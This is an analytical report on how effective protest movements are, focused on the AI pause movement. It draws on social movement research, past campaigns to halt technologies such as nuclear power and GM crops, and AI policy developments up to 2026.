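*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) describes the two kinds of success that Gamson measured. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid representative of legitimate interests. It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained benefits during the conflict or soon after. Combining the two gives four possible outcomes.

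| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Won acceptance | Full response: 20 groups (38%) | Co-optation: 5 groups (9%) |
| Did not win acceptance | Preemption: 6 groups (11%) | Collapse: 22 groups (42%) |

Of the groups, 49 percent won new advantages and 47 percent won acceptance. Both figures may overstate the chances of a movement like PauseAI, because many of the groups were labor unions, which could strike.

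Groups did better if they had a single demand, a formal organization with central leadership, and no internal factions. They did worse if they wanted to replace their opponents. Groups that used violence also succeeded more often, but Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalyzed the data in *The success of protest groups* and found that violence did little to predict success, while having many strong allies did help.

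Jack Goldstone also reanalyzed the data and disputed most of this. He found that a group's organization and tactics made no difference, and argued that groups tended to win during national crises. Gamson and others disputed his methods, and 53 groups are too few to settle the question.

PauseAI makes a single demand, as Gamson's results favor, but has few strong allies. Its demand would leave the AI companies in place, while Stop AI's permanent ban would stop several of them from pursuing the goal they exist to achieve. If Goldstone was right, whether a crisis occurs matters much more than any of these factors.

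### What later studies found

Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles that leading sociology journals published between 2001 and 2009. The articles assessed the political influence of 54 movements or movement organizations.

| Influence on policy or politics | Number of cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18 | 33% |
| Moderate | 20 | 37% |
| Weak | 12 | 22% |
| None | 3 | 6% |
| Negative | 1 | 2% |

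These results look better than Gamson's, but researchers chose the cases, and they tend to choose famous movements. Of the 54 cases, 24 were about labor, Black civil rights or feminism, which got the most newspaper coverage in the twentieth century of the movements studied. Three of those 24 (12.5 percent) showed weak or no influence. Among the other 30, 13 (43 percent) showed weak, no or negative influence. Journals may also be less willing to publish a study that finds no effect.

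In 47 of the 50 cases with a significant positive effect, the effect depended on something else, such as sympathetic politicians being in power. Amenta and colleagues conclude that the largest movements have clearly influenced some policies, but that nobody has established how much these movements matter compared with parties, voters or business.

Protest has the most influence when legislators are deciding which issues to consider. Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule, for instance, found that environmental protests led to more congressional hearings. One likely reason is that politicians commit to very little by holding a hearing, but can make powerful enemies by voting for a strict law.

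The Townsend Plan, a campaign for old-age pensions, shows that a movement can recruit many members and still be bad at legislating. It gained almost a million members in 1934 but could not present coherent testimony to Congress. Its promise of $200 a month attracted elderly members, but opponents then used the figure to turn the public against the more modest bill it sponsored. The campaign had more success in elections, and legislators it had endorsed later increased spending on old-age programs. Amenta and colleagues note that politicians fear being voted out more than they fear a group occupying their offices.

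Movements seem to have least influence over policies that involve a lot of money or political power, concern the military, divide the main political camps, or already provoke strong public opinion. A halt to frontier AI would cost investors enormous sums, and governments want the technology for their armed forces. It is therefore among the policies that movements seem least able to influence, even if it has not yet divided the parties.

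### Rain on the Tea Party

Weather can help separate the effect of a protest from the effect of the opinions behind it, since rain keeps people at home whatever they believe. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On April 15, 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in more than 500 places.

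Madestam and colleagues compared counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with counties that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed drier. The two sets of counties had voted similarly in 2008. Rain cut attendance by about half, or 0.082 percent of the county's population. In the congressional elections of November 2010, the Republican vote was lower in the rainy counties by 1.04 percent of the population. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives about 12 or 13 Republican votes for each additional protester.

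| Effect of a dry day in April 2009 | Size |
|---|---|
| People who became local Tea Party organizers | About 13% more |
| Residents strongly supporting the Tea Party in late 2010 | About 6 percentage points more |
| Republican share of the vote in 2010 | 1.55 percentage points higher |
| Votes by members of Congress in 2010 | About one more conservative vote out of 24 |

A rally can affect far more people than attend it, apparently because some attendees later organize others. The number of votes per protester is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 4 to 21. The estimate is also valid only if rain affected the election solely by shrinking the rallies, and Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may also have directly reduced news coverage.

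The Tea Party also failed to stop Democrats in Congress from passing the Affordable Care Act in March 2010. Its rallies did more to change who held office after the next election.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines Black-led protest in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests increased news coverage of civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians focused more on crime and order.

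Votes also moved in opposite directions after nonviolent and violent protests. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science teaching site. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr., to study the effect of violent protests. He estimated that they moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent that year, possibly enough to make Richard Nixon president.

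The upper estimate is five times the lower one, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Wasow estimated the effect of nonviolent protest by adjusting for differences between counties rather than by using rainfall, but organizers may still have chosen places where opinion was already changing.

Later violence has not always had the same effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that voters near the 1992 Los Angeles riot became more willing to fund public schools. Enos also urged caution about applying Wasow's results today, telling the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes had changed and that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

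### Disputes over the method

Researchers can use rain to measure the effects of protest only if rain affects the outcome through protest alone. Political scientist Jonathan Mellon reviewed studies that used weather this way and found nearly 200 other variables that researchers had linked to weather. Rain could, in principle, affect the outcome through any of them.

This objection seems weaker for the Tea Party study than for many others, because one wet day in April would have few effects that last until an election 19 months later. Neighboring counties also tend to get rain together, which can make chance patterns look significant. Madestam and colleagues checked for this by substituting the rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large as the one for the day of the protests.

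The Tea Party may have been unusual. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 American protest movements from 2017 to 2022. The protests led many people to search for the issues online, but generally did not change political attitudes or voting. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. Their study is probably the best recent evidence for predicting the effect of an ordinary protest march.

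### The 3.5 percent rule

Activists often cite a rule that a movement will win once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. The rule comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's study of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Nearly every nonviolent campaign that reached 3.5 percent succeeded.

cmarmitage points out in *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change* that Bahrain's uprising, which began in 2011, passed the 3.5 percent threshold and failed, and that most successful campaigns never reached it. A movement may also reach the threshold because the government is already collapsing and joining has become safe. Chenoweth has warned that the rule describes the past and does not predict the future, according to Resilience's *What determines the success of movements today?* (2023).

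Groups such as Extinction Rebellion still use it in their strategies, which Waging Nonviolence calls controversial. A government can fall when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying it, but a movement that wants a new law needs the government to stay in office, pass the law and enforce it.

In Britain, 3.5 percent of the population is about 2.4 million people. There is no good evidence that a pause movement of that size would win or that a smaller one would lose. The Dutch peace demonstration of 1983 drew about 3.8 percent of the population, but two years later the government agreed to accept the missiles the demonstrators opposed. The missiles never arrived, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate missiles of that kind.

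Miller's imagined march of a million people would not guarantee success either. About a million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

### What politicians notice in a protest

Charles Tilly argued that protesters try to show four things: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They may show worthiness by behaving well and bringing respected supporters, and unity by making the same demand. They show their numbers through crowds or petitions, and their commitment by accepting hardship or danger, such as standing in the rain or risking arrest.

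PauseAI uses this list to plan its lobbying. Da Rui and Fournes want politicians to see many voters making one consistent demand, and to meet in person with experienced volunteers who can argue for it well. They also favor online tools that let a supporter contact a politician in about a minute. These tools increase numbers, but a message that took a minute shows little commitment.

In a 2017 paper, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested Charles Tilly's idea that a protest's influence depends on the protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports about a demonstration, varying these four qualities. The reports affected how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. Numbers and unity had the largest effects.

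*What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover's review for Social Change Lab, similarly finds a lot of evidence that numbers and nonviolence help. It finds very little evidence that it helps to have committed protesters who come regularly. A movement still needs such people to organize everyone else, even if politicians ignore how committed they are.

The Belgian result also shows a drawback of broad coalitions. A politician watching PauseAI's joint march with Pull the Plug in February 2026 could have learned that people were worried about AI but not what they wanted done about it.

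The politicians in the experiment said what they intended to do just after watching a short report, with no lobbyist arguing the other side. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole measured votes instead. They randomly chose which Michigan legislators' constituents would be encouraged to call them in support of a bill against school bullying. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. A bill against bullying has few rich opponents, so calls for an AI pause would probably achieve less.

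### Many sympathizers and few activists

The pause movement's many sympathizers can influence policy if politicians know about them. In an experiment in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen state legislators the results of a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal. Legislators who received the results were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Pause groups could likewise give legislators district polls on halting AI development, which would cost less than a large rally. But politicians can safely ignore a majority whose members will choose candidates based on other issues.

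AI protest rallies at their present size cannot threaten many seats. The Tea Party rallies drew about 0.16 percent of the population on average, equivalent to 110,000 people in Britain. PauseAI UK's November rally reportedly drew 1,000. Even if each of those 1,000 people brought in 12 votes, as each Tea Party protester may have done, they would add 12,000 votes, or about 18 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies.

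Contacting politicians is a better use of a small number of supporters. Miller's goal of 10,000 dedicated volunteers is about 15 per constituency, enough for every member of Parliament to hear regularly from several of them. PauseAI UK's existing sign-ups would produce much less contact. If it gained between 20,000 and 90,000 in September and one in twenty wrote a letter, each member would receive between one and seven letters on average.

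PauseAI UK could instead concentrate on a few dozen MPs who sit on relevant committees or hold narrow majorities, and seek a hearing or debate before seeking a law. The Townsend Plan's failure in Congress suggests that some volunteers should do less visible work, such as preparing witnesses and learning how a bill would operate, because a hearing is of little use if the witnesses cannot explain what they want.

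## Past campaigns to halt a technology

Most studies of protest concern campaigns for rights, wages or benefits, but the pause movement wants companies to stop building something profitable. Earlier campaigns against technologies had very mixed results. Europeans kept genetically modified crops out of nearly all their fields without ever holding a huge march. The American campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race failed to win a freeze, even though it held one of the largest marches in the country's history.

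### Choosing the cases

People tend to remember the campaigns that worked. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, chose precedents for AI protest from technologies whose opponents might have had some influence. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers three technologies that societies held back despite their value. Both help explain how restraint happens, but they leave out most failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed.

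There is also a bias in the other direction. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that restraint is more common than it seems, because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. Many of its examples, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, were stopped more by cost or bureaucratic infighting than by protest.

Choosing the technologies and places before looking at the results can reduce the first bias. The table covers nuclear power in the four countries that Kitschelt compared, genetically modified (GM) crops and supersonic airliners on both sides of the Atlantic, and three campaigns for international limits on weapons. It also includes chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer, because they are the best-known case of a worldwide phase-out.

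| Campaign | Largest protest | Years to first binding national restriction | What stopped | How long it held | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep GM crops out of the EU | No known march of 10,000 in the 1990s | 1 (Austria, 1997) | New approvals | About 5 years, with little planting since | Mad cow disease |
| Keep GM crops out of the US | Up to 2 million worldwide in 2013, by organizers' estimate | None | Planting in a few counties | Not applicable | Farmers wanted the seeds |
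| End the US supersonic airliner | No mass march | 4 (1971) | Boeing's project | Over 50 years | Rising costs |
| End Concorde in Britain and France | No mass march | None | Nothing | Not applicable | National prestige |
| Stop nuclear power in the US | About 200,000 (1979) | 13 (1971) | Licensing for 18 months, later some sites | Few orders after 1974 | Slower growth in demand |
| Stop nuclear power in West Germany | Over 100,000 (1979) | About 27 (2002) | All reactors by 2023 | Still in force | Chernobyl, Fukushima |
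| Stop nuclear power in France | About 60,000 (1977) | 44 (2015) | Single sites | Cap on capacity repealed in 2023 | Little domestic fuel |
| Stop nuclear power in Sweden | Thousands | About 7 (1980) | Reactors beyond the twelfth | 30 years | Three Mile Island |
| End nuclear tests | Up to 100,000 (London, 1960) | 9 (1963) | Tests above ground by three countries | Still in force | Cuban missile crisis |
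| Freeze US and Soviet nuclear weapons | Up to 1 million (1982) | None | Nothing directly | Not applicable | Cold War |
| Ban CFCs in US spray cans | No mass march | 4 (1978) | Most spray-can uses | Still in force | Cheap substitutes |
| Ban autonomous weapons | No mass march | None in the first 10 years | Nothing | Not applicable | Military competition |

The starting dates are approximate because opposition usually began with a few people before anyone organized a national campaign. For GM crops in the EU, the count starts in 1996, although small groups had objected since the 1980s.

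### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the mid-1980s, most Europeans did not know what genetic modification was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece, and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

Several trigger events came close together. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. GM crops began arriving from America that year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Newspapers covered all three as signs that scientists and officials were taking risks with nature and food, although neither the disease nor the cloning had anything to do with GM crops.

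Campaigners then targeted shops, test fields and governments. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other large chains had followed by spring 1999. Activists tore up test plots, often at night and without telling the press, because they wanted to make trials too expensive. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

Companies needed approval to sell a new GM crop in the EU. In June 1999, five governments with enough votes to block approvals said they would do so until the EU tightened its rules, which created a moratorium without a law. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the United States and others had complained to the World Trade Organization, but farmers in Europe still grew few GM crops. In 2018 they planted about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

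Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, studied this campaign for lessons that AI campaigners could use. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history, surveyed six historians, and estimated that protest raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, but it is more credible than his estimates for other technologies, which rest on two to four hours of research each.

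The GM case is encouraging for small movements because it shows that a trigger event need not involve the technology itself, and that a few dozen activists can matter if shops and governments are already nervous. But in 2023 Harrison considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle to an AI pause, whereas Green parties sat in several European governments in the late 1990s. He also thought the biotechnology industry had probably outspent AI companies on lobbying, but that may no longer be true. The biotechnology industry spent about $140 million in the United States over five years, and Leading the Future alone began with more than two-thirds of that sum.

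GM food also offered shoppers very little, so they lost almost nothing by refusing it. Europeans were much more willing to accept genetic engineering in medicine, where the benefits were obvious. The campaign succeeded even though its claims of danger contradict the scientific consensus that approved GM foods are as safe as other foods.

### The nuclear freeze

In April 1980, Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, published a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking for a moratorium by the United States alone. Forsberg persuaded them that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both sides.

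The nuclear freeze campaign grew from local votes to a national movement in about two years. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved a freeze in November 1980, and 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings did so in March 1982. The International Disarmament Institute estimates that between 750,000 and one million people demonstrated in New York on June 12, 1982. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. About 18 million people voted, 60 percent of them in favor, according to NukeWatch.

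The freeze campaign had a harder time in Congress, where the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149 but the Senate rejected one that October. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states. Polls in 1983 had found an average of 72 percent support for the freeze, so many of its supporters must have voted for him. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* describes the New York march as the high point, after which protest steadily receded.

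The Reagan White House campaigned against the nuclear freeze movement. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who toured the country arguing against a freeze. Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement, although the FBI found no Soviet control. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* uses White House records to show that aides also planned to co-opt the movement, and that one proposed adopting the word "freeze". Maar thinks the campaign became "the victim of its own successes". Politicians used its popularity to win elections while weakening the resolution, and in 1983 Reagan announced a missile defense program that promised safety without a freeze.

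Historians disagree about whether the campaign affected arms control. Wittner argues that it did. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met Western peace activists and credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking. In 1987 he and Reagan agreed to eliminate a class of missiles.

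Other historians think Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons and needed only a willing Soviet partner. In November 1981, before the American movement peaked, he had also proposed eliminating those missiles, though many observers thought he expected the Soviets to refuse. The change in his language fits Wittner's account well, but the treaty depended much more on Gorbachev, whom American voters did not choose. Harrison similarly estimates that protest added 20 to 40 percentage points to the probability that Reagan would change course, but only 5 to 15 points to the probability of the treaties.

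### Civil nuclear power

American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban, but by the end of 1982 utilities had canceled 100 reactors, or 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists the reasons utilities gave, often several for one reactor.

| Reason | Reactors affected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in demand for electricity | About 50 |
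| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

Only the last row directly involves politics, and even there some states objected to cost or low demand. But opponents could also make a reactor harder to finance by delaying it. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979), the time needed to plan, license and build a reactor rose in about a decade from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11. A utility that borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent interest would owe $1.77 billion after six years and $2.59 billion after ten, before selling any electricity.

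Opponents used the courts and licensing hearings to cause such delays. Reason's *How We Screwed Up Nuclear Power* recounts that a 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland made regulators study environmental effects, and that they stopped issuing licenses for 18 months. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, which is hostile to the movement, reports legal challenges to 73 percent of the license applications filed between 1970 and 1972. Cohen (1979) found that such interventions greatly affected licensing and the cost of plants but did not force major changes in their design.

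*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If high wages or land prices had been the cause, coal plants should have cost more there too.

The nuclear industry's economic trouble started before the largest protests. Utilities had deferred 70 reactors and canceled nine by the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire in 1977, and the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Opposition probably turned an industry slowdown into a much longer halt.

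In *Stopping Nuclear Power Plants*, Sirico (2009), who was part of the anti-nuclear movement, recalls ballot initiatives in seven states. A 1976 California law barred new plants until the country had solved the problem of nuclear waste. That condition resembles the one PauseAI proposes for ending a pause.

Opponents of nuclear power also had help from competing industries. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that reactor construction fell sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, mainly in democracies. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies then became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches. Halting a technology can do great harm. The study, which is preliminary, estimates that the resulting air pollution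 shortened lives worldwide by a total of 318 million years. That figure leaves out any accidents that the missing reactors might have caused.

### How long nuclear bans last

Several countries reconsidered their nuclear bans in 2026. In September, Italy's Senate gave final approval to a law allowing nuclear power again, ending a ban that dated from a 1987 popular vote (nuclear-news, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). New reactors are still years away.

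Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants took effect in 2018, and parliament voted to lift it in June 2026 (Blackburn, *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants*, 2026). Opponents of lifting the ban collected more than 125,000 signatures, above the 50,000 needed to force a referendum, so voters will decide (nuclear-news, *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants*, 2026). Taiwan's last reactor shut down in 2025, and voters chose in November 2026 to end the phase-out policy (nuclear-news, *Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy*, 2026).

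*muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on whether a long AI pause is possible, finds that most historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. Recent reversals suggest that many pauses end sooner, especially when energy becomes scarce or memories of an accident fade.

### Restraint without mass protest

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own work without any public campaign. In mid-1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The committee feared that the experiments might accidentally create organisms that cause cancer, as Quartz recounts. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people meeting at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

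The pause on gene-splicing experiments lasted about seven months, and the researchers expected to resume. They were a small community, mostly in the United States, with little money at stake yet. The Soviet Union kept using gene splicing in its secret biological weapons program. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* compares this pause with the 2023 letter on AI, which did not lead to one. Elon Musk signed the letter and started an AI company the same year. Berg and his colleagues asked for a halt to their own experiments, while most people who signed the AI letter did not run a leading lab.

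Employees can have some of the same power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes their early successes to a shared culture and to a shortage of skilled researchers, who were hard to replace. Google announced its exit from the Pentagon's Project Maven about two months after 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project in April 2018. But the Pentagon found other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025. Employees may also lose bargaining power as AI does more of the labs' research.

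Insiders have failed to halt a technology when governments saw a military rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

Small groups of outsiders can also succeed without mass protest if the researchers are receptive. Mass protest is not always enough, as the freeze campaign shows. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups objected to a Harvard balloon test meant to prepare for experiments in reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold about a month later, and the university eventually abandoned the project.

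### What made halting easier or harder

Blocking a site has usually been easier than stopping research. Residents can pressure a local council or refuse access to land. Campaigners stopped planned reactors at Wyhl in West Germany and Plogoff in France while both countries built others. Local moratoriums on data centers follow the same pattern. The pause in recombinant DNA research and the halting of Harvard's balloon experiment are exceptions, because both involved few researchers, who had no product to sell.

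Stopping construction can slow research indirectly. AI Impacts notes that a technology normally gets cheaper each time its total production doubles, so engineers who build fewer reactors learn less about building them well.

Opponents did better when the technology had a substitute. Spray cans could use other gases, European farmers could grow ordinary maize, and utilities could burn coal or gas. Opponents also did better when a technology's benefits were spread thinly. Cleaner air from nuclear power would have helped millions of people slightly, but no company could charge them for it. Concorde is a partial exception, because the British and French governments paid for it even though ordinary jets were a good substitute.

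Military rivalry made restraint harder but not impossible. In 1963, during the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty reduced the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, but it didn't stop the arms race, because the three countries could keep testing underground.

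### How AI differs

AI develops faster than most of these technologies. American campaigners took four years to stop the supersonic airliner, slightly longer than the time between GPT-4's release and December 2026. A reactor also stays in one place for a decade while opponents fight it in court. A company can train several generations of models in that time.

The concentrated supply of chips helps AI campaigners. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that only dozens of advanced factories make the chips that near-term AI progress depends on. A few governments could therefore restrict a large share of the world's supply, which would be much harder to do with seeds or spray cans.

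However, better algorithms weaken such controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a developer would need only 1/243 as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a sixfold annual reduction, at which rate the developer would need 1/7,776. The proposed agreement would therefore restrict some research as well as chips. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* predicts that algorithmic progress would slow greatly during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere.

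Companies can also capture much more of AI's value than utilities could capture from clean air. Worldwide sales of GM seeds reached $2.3 billion in 1999, while Anthropic alone reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 in its securities filing. More than a billion people use AI, so a ban on existing models would take away something familiar, unlike a ban on GM food. A pause on new frontier models would probably meet less resistance, because current ones would stay available.

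Rivalry between the United States and China makes AI resemble nuclear weapons more than crops. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews lessons from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One lesson is that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan that preserves one country's lead. The review also notes that powerful new technologies can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most still fail.

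*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the United States could act first with a short domestic pause, because most frontier development takes place there. But AI Impacts argues that a partial halt would help less with AI than it did with nuclear power. Stopping half of all reactors removes roughly half the danger, whereas one sufficiently dangerous AI system could threaten everyone, wherever a company built it.

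### The base rate

Within ten years, three of the twelve campaigns in the first table (25 percent) won a national or EU-wide halt to the main activity they opposed. They were the campaigns against GM crops in Europe, the American supersonic airliner and CFCs in American spray cans. Counting the partial victories in Sweden and on nuclear testing raises the share to five in twelve, or 42 percent.

Twelve cases leave a lot of uncertainty. If they were a random sample, the 95 percent range for the rate of full victories would be about 5 to 57 percent, or 15 to 72 percent if partial victories count. But the sample is not random. The four nuclear power campaigns influenced each other, and all twelve campaigns are fairly famous. If another twelve similar campaigns failed and few people remember them, the rate of full victories would fall to 12.5 percent.

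None of the twelve campaigns stopped the development of a technology worldwide within ten years. The campaign against CFCs came closest, with an international treaty after 13 years, but it phased the chemicals out gradually. Laplace's rule gives a simple estimate of the probability of success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimate is one in fourteen, or about 7 percent, though a true rate as high as 22 percent would still be compatible with twelve failures.

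The 25 percent figure is more relevant to a halt in the United States alone, and the 7 percent figure to the global halt that PauseAI wants. Both are probably too high for AI, because none of the three full victories involved a technology that rival powers considered vital to their security.

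## Whether the movement has slowed frontier AI

A movement that cannot halt a technology may still delay it, as opponents of nuclear power delayed many American reactors. For the pause movement to have delayed frontier AI, it must have increased attention to the dangers, and that attention must have led governments or companies to adopt binding limits. Those limits must then have held and made frontier models arrive later than they otherwise would have.

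There is good evidence that the movement has drawn attention, and some evidence that governments and companies responded. There is very little evidence that a binding limit has delayed a frontier model. The best-documented delay comes from residents who block data centers, and most of them do not belong to the pause movement.

### The 2023 letter

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies for a six-month pause, but it did not get one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, and he criticized the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI had apparently already decided to hold off on GPT-5, so the letter probably did not cause that decision.

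Governments took more notice of AI in 2023. Britain announced the first AI Safety Summit in June and created what is now its AI Security Institute in November. The letter probably contributed, but so did ChatGPT, which had made AI familiar to ordinary voters. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also met the prime minister in May and signed a statement on the risk of extinction a few days later. The letter, meeting, statement and summit announcement came within about three months, so nobody can say how much each mattered.

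### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's letter to Hassabis in August 2025 is a better test because it concerned one company and one broken commitment. Google had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it let the institute test Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter.

Google's competitors already allowed such tests. In late 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Google therefore had a reason to return to the usual practice even without the letter to Hassabis. But the *TIME* article that revealed the letter also established that the British institute had not had early access, so PauseAI UK can claim some credit for the publicity.

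The probability that the letter made the difference depends heavily on what Google would have done without it. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance of early access without the letter and an 85 percent chance with it. Given that Google granted access, the probability that the letter made the difference is (85 − 70) ÷ 85, or about 18 percent. If the chances were 30 and 45 percent, that probability would be about 33 percent. These numbers are invented, and only people inside Google could supply better ones.

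Even if the letter was decisive, it may not have delayed anything. A company can give testers a model while it finishes its own checks, and there is no sign that Google postponed Gemini 3 Pro for the institute.

The letter had a clearer effect in Parliament. According to PauseAI UK, several of the MPs who signed it later spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that the group had proposed and helped organize. The group also sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches, though such debates cannot change the law. The critic who disputed Miller's growth figures also asked how many MPs had used the group's notes, and recalled hearing that only one or two had attended its screening of a film about a California AI bill.

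### Laws in California and New York

That bill, SB 1047, was the most serious attempt by an American legislature to set a binding limit. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. California's legislature passed it in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

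In September 2025 Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval to train or release a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote with state senator Andrew Gounardes, would originally have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, so it is very unlikely to have delayed a model yet.

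Pause groups helped with SB 1047 but did not lead the campaign. The Future of Life Institute backed the bill, and PauseAI supporters wrote letters in its favor. Its official sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, none of which makes a pause its main demand. Two of the three also sponsored SB 53. Both states could keep these laws partly because the U.S. Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ban on enforcing them. Pause groups contributed little to that vote.

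Supporters of the movement can plausibly argue that SB 1047, though vetoed, helped lead to the weaker SB 53. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended the kind of transparency rules that became law. But complying with SB 53 probably takes a developer some staff time and causes no delay.

### Washington's actions in 2026

The American government went further in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October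 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Anthropic's customers lost access to the two models for 19 days. This was a binding restriction on frontier AI, but it applied to existing models, and there is no public sign that Anthropic stopped training their successors.

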